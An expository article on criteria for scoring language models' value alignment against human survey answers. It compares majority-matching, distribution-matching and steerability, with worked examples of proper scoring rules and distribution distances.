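# Majority-Matching, Distribution-Matching and Steerability as Criteria of Value Alignment in Language Models

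## The three criteria and the terms they use

Large language models are programs that predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Researchers often study the values a model expresses by giving it questions from opinion polls and moral-judgement studies and comparing its answers with people's. These questions have no answer key and people disagree about them, so researchers have to decide what it would mean for a model to match the public.

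Majority-matching, distribution-matching and steerability set different standards for how a well-aligned model should answer a yes-or-no survey question on which 60% of respondents said yes and 40% said no. Under majority-matching, the model should answer yes, because most people did. Under distribution-matching, it should answer yes 60% of the time and no the rest of the time. Under steerability, its default answer matters less than whether it can answer as older people do when a user asks for their view, and as younger people do when a user asks for theirs. A model that always answers yes is perfect by majority-matching, but by distribution-matching it gives yes 40 percentage points too much probability.

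### Describing the answers

The human answer distribution is the set of shares of a defined group of people who chose each option, here 0.6 and 0.4. To compute it, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, add up individual survey responses, each multiplied by a weight:

$$D_H(q)=\sum_{h\in H} w_h\,F(h,q)$$

Here $F(h,q)$ is the option that respondent $h$ chose on question $q$, and the weights $w_h$ sum to one. Equal weights count every respondent the same. Polling organisations also supply unequal weights. For example, if a poll reached too few people under 30, each of them can be given more weight. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, builds its human distributions the same way.

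The result is an estimate. If 60% of 1,000 equally weighted respondents drawn at random answer yes, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points. With 50 respondents the margin is about 14 points, so it is possible that most of the group would answer no.

The majority answer is the option that the most people chose, even where its share is below half, as with the leading option in a 40/35/25 split. Its share is the consensus level. Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over all the options:

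$$H=-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y$$

Entropy is zero when everybody agrees and, for two options, peaks at 1 bit when the split is even. A 95/5 split has an entropy of 0.29 bits and a 60/40 split 0.97 bits, so by this measure the 60/40 question is almost as divided as a two-option question can be, despite a 20-point lead for yes. The consensus level determines the entropy when there are two options, but not when there are three. For example, 60/40/0 and 60/20/20 splits both have a consensus level of 60%, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

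A model's answer distribution covers the same options. Santurkar and colleagues measured it with the log-probability distribution, the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters as its next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A researcher can instead sample many answers, or have the model write out percentages, which are called a verbalized distribution. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), verbalized distributions come closer to the shape of human opinion, while log-probability distributions tend to concentrate on one or two options, and the two can differ even in which answer is most likely.

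Collapse means that a model puts nearly all of its probability on one option when people are divided. Santurkar and colleagues found it in text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, which typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a more recent case, using short scenarios with two possible actions. Where people split about evenly between the actions, many models were close to 50 percentage points away from the human share, which is the largest gap possible on an evenly split question and means choosing the same action nearly every time. The gap shrank for most models as human agreement rose, as expected, since near-certainty is roughly the right distribution when 95% of people agree.

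### Base models and post-training

How a model spreads its answers depends partly on how developers trained it. They first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which yields a base model. The loss they minimise at this stage, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, draw the consequence for opinions: if internet users often answer a question in writing, this loss pushes the model to give each answer in proportion to its use. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, accordingly describe base models as somewhat aligned with the distribution of opinions in their training text. (That text is no survey sample. People who write a lot online count for more in it.)

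Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good responses, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's ratings, then train the language model to give responses with high predicted ratings. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model gives each response in proportion to how many people prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% another, always giving the more popular response earns the highest average reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current post-training can make a model's answers match the distribution of human answers less closely.

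### The criteria in notation

Write $P_H(y\mid x,g)$ for the share of group $g$ that chose option $y$ on question $x$, and $P_M(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the same option by default. A model meets the majority-matching criterion on a question when its most probable option is the group's majority answer:

$$\arg\max_y P_M(y\mid x)=\arg\max_y P_H(y\mid x,g)$$

Distribution-matching compares every option, so that a close second place in the survey should be a close second place in the model:

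$$P_M(y\mid x)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g)\quad\text{for every } y$$

For steerability the prompt itself names the group, written $s=g$, and the comparison runs over a list of groups $\mathcal{G}$:

$$P_M(y\mid x,\,s=g)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g)\quad\text{for every } y \text{ and every } g\in\mathcal{G}$$

Majority-matching and distribution-matching are rules for comparing answers, while steerability is mainly a condition under which researchers collect them. Researchers can then compare those answers with a group's full distribution, as in the formula, or with only its majority answer, so two studies of steerability may measure rather different things.

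All three formulas contain $g$, so they yield a score only once $g$ is specified, and that score is correct for that reference population. Suppose the 60/40 public consists of two equally large groups, one split 80/20 and the other 40/60. A model that always answers yes gives the majority answer of the whole public and of the 80/20 group, but the minority answer of the 40/60 group. A model with a 60/40 default fits the whole public exactly but is 20 points off for each group. A steerable model would move to 80/20 or 40/60 on request.

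For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues treat alignment as relative to the population it is measured against, and point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. The reference population is usually obvious for a survey simulation but isn't for a general product, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open whose distribution a system like ChatGPT should reproduce.

### Where the distinctions came from

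The distinction between default fit and steerability goes back to OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from 1,498 questions in Pew Research's polls of the US public. They gave nine models each question without added context and measured how closely each model's answer distribution matched those of the public and of 60 demographic groups, which they called representativeness. Then they put a description of a group before the question and measured the fit to that group again, which they called steerability. A model can in principle be highly steerable towards two groups that disagree, even though its default distribution cannot fit both.

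Sorensen and colleagues turned such distinctions into a general taxonomy a year later. They define three forms of pluralism, the capacity of a system to represent diverse human values. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give any particular response as the reference population is. A steerably pluralistic model gives responses that faithfully reflect an attribute named in the request, which may be a group of people, but also a school of philosophy or a single value. An Overton pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers instead of choosing among them.

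The roadmap also sorts benchmarks into three types. Multi-objective benchmarks report several scores side by side. Trade-off steerable benchmarks test whether a model can shift between different weightings of those scores on request. Jury-pluralistic benchmarks represent raters individually and combine their ratings through an explicit welfare function, which can be a plain average or count only the least satisfied rater. The function must therefore make explicit how much weight a badly served minority gets.

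*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) keeps the taxonomy's three forms as objectives and crosses them in a matrix with three kinds of human reference: an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes. A national sample counts as an aggregate population unless the study conditions on geography or compares places. The survey covers 70 works available by 14 October 2026. Only 29 declare both an objective and an empirical human reference, as the matrix requires. These account for 38 entries because some works test more than one combination.

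| Objective | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

The counts come from one search with one coder per work, and Wu and Bodhwani do not present them as a census of the field. The labels also required some judgement. One work that its authors framed as distributional went into the Overton row because it measured how many human viewpoints a model covered, not how often each occurred. The zero for steering towards an aggregate population is probably weak evidence of neglect, since generic steering towards a perspective often specifies no population.

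### Why majority-matching is on neither list

Both lists classify ways a model can represent disagreement, which a single answer does not do. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a system that must ultimately act may need one broadly acceptable response, but they distinguish this from representing the range of people's preferences and how common each one is. Sorensen and colleagues are more critical. They argue that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise, and that researchers who ask which group a model resembles should compare whole distributions.

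Majority-matching is nonetheless common in practice, often under the name of accuracy. Researchers routinely ask several people to label each item and treat the most common label as correct. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) scores a panel of nine language models against the majority label of 100 annotators. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study then checks the result by measuring the total variation distance between the panel's votes and the annotators', which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The mean distance was 0.192 on the third of items where the annotators' labels had the lowest entropy, meaning the least disagreement, and 0.345 on the third with the highest. These are judgements about language, not values, but they show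 that a majority label leaves out the most on items where annotators disagree most.

Majority-matching also appears in the pluralist categories. Sorensen and colleagues mention accuracy as one possible measure of distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani classify two examples of majority-matching as steerable pluralism because each has a named group in the prompt. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues, uses each subgroup's modal preference as its target. DVMap, a training method by Zhu and colleagues, filters out substantial disagreement within groups before training begins.

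Even the roadmap's own definitions leave room for majority-matching. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. If an answer falls short of that but significant swaths of the population accept it, they call it reasonable. When a yes-or-no question splits people 95/5, the majority answer comes close to counting as correct, provided the 95% holds up across backgrounds. When the split is 60/40, yes and no are both reasonable. The roadmap gives no threshold between the two cases.

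## Scoring a model against the majority answer

To score a model by majority-matching, researchers collect several people's judgments of each item and reduce them to one label. They then get one answer per item from the model and count how often it matches the label. The procedure comes from text classification, where researchers often call these labels a gold standard. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, call a label chosen by majority vote a "hard label" and note that researchers typically discard the disagreement behind it. In their experiments, the hard-label baseline picked a class at random when the annotators reached no consensus.

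Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, applied the procedure to 4,407 everyday statements. They recruited 2,046 people online, and about 23 of them on average rated each statement. The label was the answer, agree or disagree, that at least half of the raters gave. The model's answer was whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability. For the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of the 21 raters agreed, so the label was "agree". Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus disagreed, as nine of the raters had, and was marked wrong. The label is also rather uncertain, because if the public were evenly split, 21 randomly chosen raters would still produce 12 or more votes for "agree" about one time in three.

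### Majority labels in moral benchmarks

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, an early test of whether language models can predict widespread moral judgments. It covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The dataset excludes items on which annotators agreed too little. Its longer scenarios come from Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, and a separate set contains about 1,000 split cases. *JETHICS* (2025), a similar Japanese dataset, also excludes examples with split evaluations. After such filtering, the majority answer is nearly everybody's answer, at least among the people who voted, so the choice of criterion matters much less. However, the score then covers only questions on which people already agree.

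In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model, Delphi, to predict moral judgments using the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi agreed with the labels 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the period. GPT-3 was used off the shelf, so part of the gap may come from Delphi having learned how these particular annotators label things.

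Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model, one that captures what people judge to be right. They borrow from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that ethics must also go beyond describing people's judgments, and sometimes reject a widely held belief because it is unjust. A model that rejected such a belief would lose credit when scored against crowd labels.

Another common source of labels is "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters choose among four verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, or nobody is. A post takes the verdict of its most popular comment (Stagkos Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos, 2022, *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*). This may not be the verdict most commenters gave, since one well-written comment can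 collect the most upvotes. Early votes can also influence later ones, a problem that *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) calls path dependency. Stagkos Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos trained BERT, an older language model, to predict verdicts. It reached 86% accuracy on single comments but only 62% on posts, presumably in part because a comment's wording reveals its verdict.

Researchers also decide how many verdicts to keep. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which uses posts with at least 50 judgments, merges the four verdicts into "at fault" and "not at fault" for the poster. Merging can change the majority answer. Suppose 40% of commenters blame the poster alone, 35% blame the other party, 20% blame nobody and 5% blame everyone. The most common of the four verdicts is that the poster alone is at fault, but after merging, 55% of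 commenters count as saying the poster is not at fault.

The prompt usually forces the model to make a single choice. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), models may answer Norm Bank items only with "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable", and must give Reddit posts one of the four verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fifth option, that the post contains too little information, which allows a model to abstain when a post is unclear.

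### Partial credit and mean ratings

Exact match gives one point for the right option and none for any other. On a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", this treats a miss by one step like a miss by four. Soft accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. In the version that *Speak vs. Know* uses, $i_M$ is the position of the model's most likely answer on a scale with $n$ options, and $i_H$ is the position of the majority answer:

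$$\text{soft accuracy}=1-\frac{|i_M-i_H|}{n-1}$$

On a five-point scale, an option one step from the majority answer scores 0.75, and one at the opposite end scores 0. The middle option never scores below 0.5, so a model can get a respectable score by ignoring the question and always picking the middle.

The formula comes from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024), which compared models with individual respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. The researchers described a respondent to the model by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, asked it to answer 30 of the survey's questions as that person, and compared its answers with the real ones. For unordered options and "don't know" responses, they counted only exact matches.

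Giving partial credit changed the ranking. For Egyptian respondents, GPT-3.5 had the highest soft score of the four models, at 48.6%, while AceGPT-Chat, a model with extra Arabic training, scored 47.8%. On exact match, AceGPT-Chat led 29.7% to 26.0%.

When the reference is individual respondents, the fixed answer with the best soft accuracy is the median, which may differ from the majority answer. The median is the option chosen by the middle respondent when all respondents are lined up along the scale. Suppose the shares on a five-point scale are 40, 5, 15, 5 and 35%. The first option is the majority answer and scores 0.525 on average, while the middle option scores 0.60, although only 15% of respondents chose it.

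Researchers can also compare mean ratings. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) rescales survey answers to run from 0 to 1, then averages the squared difference between the model's sampled answers and the population's mean. If $a$ is a sampled answer and $\mu$ is the human mean, the expected error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-\mu)^2]=(\mathbb{E}[a]-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

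Because of the variance term, any spread in the model's answers counts as error. If half the public answers 0 and half answers 1, a model that samples in the same proportions has an error of 0.25, while a model that always gives 0.5, an answer nobody chose, has an error of zero.

Researchers can instead correlate the model's mean ratings with the mean human ratings across items. On yes-or-no items, the mean human rating is the share of people who said yes, so the correlation, unlike a score against the majority answer, distinguishes a 51/49 item from a 99/1 item. But adding a constant to all the model's ratings, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the correlation. If a model's probability of yes were always 0.4 plus a fifth of the human share, it would correlate perfectly with the human share while never leaving the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

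In a related analysis, Nguyen and colleagues treated the model's probability of "yes" as the share of a simulated population that agrees. They measured the level of agreement about each statement within the simulated population and within the human one, then correlated the two measures. The best correlation was 0.43. The corresponding reliability of the human ratings was 0.60, so noise in the human data explains only part of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

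### What accuracy rewards

Whether accuracy depends on how a model spreads its probability across the options is determined by how researchers take its answer. If they take the most probable option, only the identity of that option affects the score. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 1.00, so this version of accuracy neither rewards nor discourages collapse onto one option.

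*Speak vs. Know* shows how much a score based only on the top answer can miss. The study asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to answer as people from 66 countries and regions. The soft accuracy of its top answer was 0.813 when taken from the log-probability distribution and 0.791 when taken from the verbalized one. On a score that compares whole distributions, where 1 is a perfect match, the verbalized distribution did better, scoring 0.865 against 0.804 for the log-probability distribution.

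Sampling changes the incentive. Write $y^*$ for the majority answer. A model that draws its answer at random from its own distribution $P_M$ matches the label with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}]=P_M(y^*)$$

The score rises in a straight line with the probability on the majority answer, so the best strategy is to put everything there. Comparing the sampled answer with a randomly drawn respondent, instead of with the majority label, seems fairer to minorities. The expected score is then

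$$\mathbb{E}[\text{match}]=\sum_y P_M(y)\,P_H(y)$$

This is an average of the human shares, weighted by the model's probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the best strategy is again to put all the probability on the most popular option. (A proper scoring rule, by contrast, has its best expected value when the model's probabilities equal the human shares.)

For the item that 60% of people answer with yes and 40% with no, the scores come out as follows:

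| Scoring method | Model that gives yes 0.60 | Model that gives yes 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer against the majority answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One sampled answer against the majority answer | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Most common of five sampled answers against the majority answer | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| One sampled answer against a random respondent | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The 0.52 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, the chance that model and respondent both say yes or both say no. A model that reproduces the public's distribution exactly therefore scores lower than one that always gives the majority answer, even when every respondent counts equally in the reference. The five-sample row matters because AlKhamissi and colleagues took the most common of five samples as the model's answer. With more samples, the result approaches the top-answer row, and the variation in the model's answers is lost before scoring.

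Some benchmarks compute the random-respondent score by scoring each answer as the share of people who chose it. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025) adopts this method from KorNAT, a benchmark of Korean social values. On KorNAT's five-point items, a model that always chose the most popular option would get the highest attainable score, 0.450, which means agreeing with 45% of respondents on average. KorNAT's creators responded by merging the scale into disagree, neutral and agree. This can raise the highest attainable score, but a model still scores best by always choosing the most popular answer.

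### What a single label leaves out

When researchers reduce the votes on each item to a majority label, an item with a 51/49 split counts as much as one with a 99/1 split. A model that misses only a 99/1 item therefore gets the same score as a model that misses only a 51/49 item, although the first disagreed with almost everyone and the second agreed with 49% of people.

The close item's label is also little better than chance. If the true split is 51/49 and 23 people rate the item, their majority will match the true majority only about 54% of the time. A second group of raters would therefore overturn many labels in a benchmark with many close items. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the labels, though close votes may not be the only cause.

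With three or more options, the "correct" answer may be one that most people did not choose. If 34% of people choose the first option and 33% choose each of the other two, the first option becomes the label. A model that assigns the options probabilities of 33, 34 and 33% then gets no credit under top-answer scoring, even though each probability is within one percentage point of the human share.

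### The case for a single answer

Some tasks do need one answer. A moderation system, for example, must either remove a post or leave it up. If its operator accepts that the majority should decide, then accuracy against the majority answer measures the right thing. When 60% of people favor removing a post, a system that removed it at random 60% of the time would be worse for everyone who wants predictable rules.

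Scoring against the majority answer also requires less data. Many datasets have only a handful of votes per item. The two that Wu and colleagues used had between one and six annotators. Three votes can be enough to choose a label, but they give only a very rough estimate of a distribution. Modelling each annotator separately requires even more data. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which takes this approach to classifying moral texts, describes an earlier attempt whose predictions for individual annotators varied substantially because there was so little data on each person.

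The best-known theoretical defence is that majorities average out individual mistakes. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election-related posts, relies on this when it takes the majority vote of three workers as the true label, arguing that voting works particularly well when annotators differ in expertise. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the idea a precise form in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote between two options, one of which is correct, and each person independently picks the correct one with probability $p$. The majority is correct with probability

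$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, while the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 83% with 21 and 98% with 101. Under these conditions, researchers are justified in treating dissenting votes as noise and marking a model down for agreeing with them.

The theorem holds only when all of its conditions are met. If $p$ is 0.4, perhaps because the item is misleading, the same formula gives a 98% chance that a majority of 101 people will be wrong. The votes must also be independent, but Reddit's voters can see how others have voted. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, combining three language models generally improved agreement with the workers' majority, but increasing the number to five slightly reduced it. Shared errors might explain the decline, but so might the addition of weaker models.

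Even where a correct label exists, the minority votes can be useful. Wu and colleagues assumed a single true label and tested on items with high agreement and confidence. They then trained classifiers either on hard labels or on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. Soft labels did better at predicting the hard label, with scores of 68.7 against 66.9 on posts about vaccines and 67.7 against 65.2 on debunked claims about COVID-19. (The score is macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes.)

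### When people disagree about values

The jury theorem also requires that one of the options be correct, which may not hold for contested moral questions. Suppose 60% of the public thinks that an employee should report a friend who steals from the company, and 40% puts loyalty first. With $p$ at 0.6, the formula gives a 98% chance that most of a random group of 101 people will favour reporting. A poll of that size will therefore probably identify the more popular answer, but that doesn't show that the other 40% are wrong. Polling a million people would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

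*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes disagreement on subjective tasks as constitutive, meaning that it is part of what there is to measure and that there is no single correct label. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) takes a similar view of hate speech and offensive language, finding a single label adequate under full agreement but not when several interpretations are equally valid. A moral realist could reply that contested moral questions do have correct answers. The jury theorem would then apply only if people were more likely than not to find the correct answer and did so independently of each other. People who grew up with the same religion or politics are hardly independent on moral questions.

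*AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. In one simulation, the annotators belonged to a larger and a smaller group with different values, and each group had its own true label for every item. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool, even though its labels were true by the smaller group's standard. Neither this test nor accuracy against a majority label can distinguish a model that makes mistakes from one that shares a minority's values.

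Low agreement alone doesn't show whether annotators were careless or sincerely disagreed. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for a well-known dataset of emotions and 0.46 for one of hate speech, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Who disagrees, and how consistently, is better evidence. If dissent is mostly error, different people should end up in the minority from item to item, and many should change their answers when asked again. If it reflects values, the same people should keep voting together and give the same answers later. Researchers can't check this if a dataset stores only the majority label.

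The wording of the question also matters. Nguyen and colleagues asked both participants and models whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. The majority answer is the right label for the second question, because that question asks what most people think. But the first asks for the respondent's own view, which someone in the minority can give truthfully. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that 80% of success is showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so under majority-matching it gained a point for the prediction and lost one for the opinion.

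## Scoring a model against the full spread of answers

Distribution-matching needs a score that is best when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Agreement with randomly drawn respondents fails this test, because a model maximises it by always giving the most common answer. Weather forecasters faced the same problem. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability of rain and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. He worried that a badly designed score would tempt forecasters to announce probabilities they did not believe.

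### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty $s(Q,y)$ to a forecast $Q$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. In an opinion survey, the model's answer distribution is the forecast and each respondent's answer is an outcome. If the respondents' answers follow the distribution $P$, the expected penalty is

$$S(P,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,s(Q,y)$$

The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than $P$ itself:

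$$S(P,P)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

The rule is strictly proper if every forecast other than $P$ does worse. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.)

The log score, $s(Q,y)=-\log_2 Q(y)$, is strictly proper. To see why, add and subtract the entropy of the human answers:

$$-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 Q(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)}_{\text{human entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}}_{\text{Kullback-Leibler divergence}}$$

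The model has no influence on the first term. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$, is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This follows from the fact that $\ln t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Summing over the options that somebody chose,

$$\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\le\sum_y P(y)\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}-1\right)=\sum_y Q(y)-1\le 0$$

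The left side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed (in natural units instead of bits), so the divergence can't be negative.

Brier's squared error splits in the same way. On a yes-or-no question where a share $p$ of people say yes and the model gives yes a probability of $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term again depends only on the public's answers, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. With more than two options, the penalty is the sum of the squared errors over all of them, and its expected value is $1-\sum_y P(y)^2$ plus $\sum_y (Q(y)-P(y))^2$. Brier's own formula sums over all options even when there are two, which doubles the penalty without changing any ranking.

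On the question that 60% of people answer with yes, the single-option version and the log score come out as follows:

| Model's probability of yes | Expected squared error | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | infinite |

Both rules give the honest forecast the best score, but they penalize collapse very differently. The squared error of a model that leans towards yes cannot exceed 0.40 on this question. The log score has no such limit, since every tenfold cut in the probability of no adds about 1.3 bits. If that probability reaches zero, a single respondent who says no makes the model's average score over the whole benchmark infinite. Researchers can avoid this by giving every option a small minimum probability, but then the penalty for a collapsed model depends largely on the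 minimum they picked.

In the table, a flat guess, which gives every option the same probability, scores only 0.01 worse than the true distribution by squared error and 0.03 bits worse by the log score.

A raw score means little unless we know how divided people are on the questions, because it includes the human term. Even a perfect model's expected log score is over three times as high on a 60/40 question as on a 95/5 one. This doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same questions, since the human term is the same for each model. Researchers should subtract the human term before comparing scores across different sets of questions.

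Proper scoring rules are practical for datasets with few votes per item because researchers can score the model against each respondent separately and average the results, without needing a reliable estimate of the shares for any one question. With enough questions, the model with the best average score will still be the one whose probabilities are closest to the true shares, by that rule's own measure of closeness.

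### Distances between distributions

Most benchmarks instead compute the human shares first and then measure how far the model's distribution is from them, in some cases using the KL divergence. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) compares a language model with national samples from the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, Johnson finds that the model's answers are closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands.

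The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the model always outputs yes and the public splits 60/40 in favour of yes, the divergence from the public to the model is infinite, but from the model to the public it is 0.74 bits. In the second direction the model's probabilities supply the weights, so an option the model never gives adds nothing to the sum. Researchers who want to penalise collapse heavily therefore need the first direction.

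Total variation distance is always finite and doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses it for these reasons and because it is easy to interpret. A distance of 0.19 means that 19 percentage points of the model's probability are on the wrong options. For a model that puts all its probability on the majority answer, the distance equals one minus the majority's share, or 0.40 on a 60/40 question and 0.05 on a 95/5 question.

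The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It compares each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

$M$ gives some probability to every option that either distribution uses, so the divergence is always finite. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 to 1. *Mind the Gap* uses this divergence to measure how well its models fit Asian public opinion, along with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares.

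Jensen-Shannon gives small errors much less weight than total variation does. On the 60/40 question, the collapsed model is four times as far from the public as a flat guess by total variation (0.40 against 0.10), but about 32 times as far by Jensen-Shannon (0.24 bits against 0.007). Using Jensen-Shannon therefore helps a model with many small errors relative to one with a few large ones. In practice the choice may not matter much. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two measures, although GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were almost tied, swapped ranks.

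### When the answers have an order

All of these measures ignore the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all". Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal", while one model always gives the next option, "a fair amount", and another always gives "not at all". The total variation distance from the respondents is 1 for both models, even though the first model's answer is closer to theirs.

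They therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that moving all of the probability by one step costs 1. With ordered options there is a simple formula. If $F_P(k)$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ or an earlier one, and $F_Q(k)$ is the model's probability for the same options,

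$$\mathrm{WD}(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

For a single question, OpinionQA's alignment score divides this by the largest possible distance and subtracts the result from one:

$$A(P,Q)=1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

$N$ is the number of options, and a perfect match scores 1. The score for a set of questions is the average over them. On the four-point scale above, the model that answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and the model that answers "not at all" scores 0. When each distribution puts all its probability on a single option, the formula reduces to soft accuracy.

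Some options have no natural place on a scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave out "refused" and compare refusal rates separately. If the last option is a hedge, such as "about the same", they place it at the mean of the other options. For example, if "better" is 1 and "worse" is 2, "about the same" is 1.5.

Taking the order of the answers into account also makes the score penalise collapse less. Suppose a public is split evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale. A model that always picks the second option, which no respondent chose, still gets an alignment score of 0.50, even though its total variation distance from the public is the maximum possible.

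*Speak vs. Know* reports the same effect in real models. A log-probability distribution usually concentrates on an option next to the majority answer, so the probability only has to move a short distance to match the human distribution. On a question about how likely people were to read various books, GPT-4.1's log-probability distribution was 0.70 from the human one by total variation but only 0.37 by Wasserstein distance, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. For its verbalized distribution, the Wasserstein distance was just 0.10 lower than the total variation. A researcher who mainly wants to detect collapse should therefore report total variation as well, even for ordered answers.

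### Shares of a group or single respondents

Every distance described so far is zero when the model's distribution equals the group's, so a model compared with the group's shares scores best by matching them. If the researcher instead measures the distance to each respondent's answer separately and then averages the results, a different distribution can score best.

Take absolute distance on the 60/40 question. Measured against the shares, it is $|q-0.6|$, which is 0 for the honest model, 0.10 for a flat guess and 0.40 for a model that always says yes. Now count each respondent as 1 or 0 and average the distances:

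$$0.6\,(1-q)+0.4\,q=0.6-0.2\,q$$

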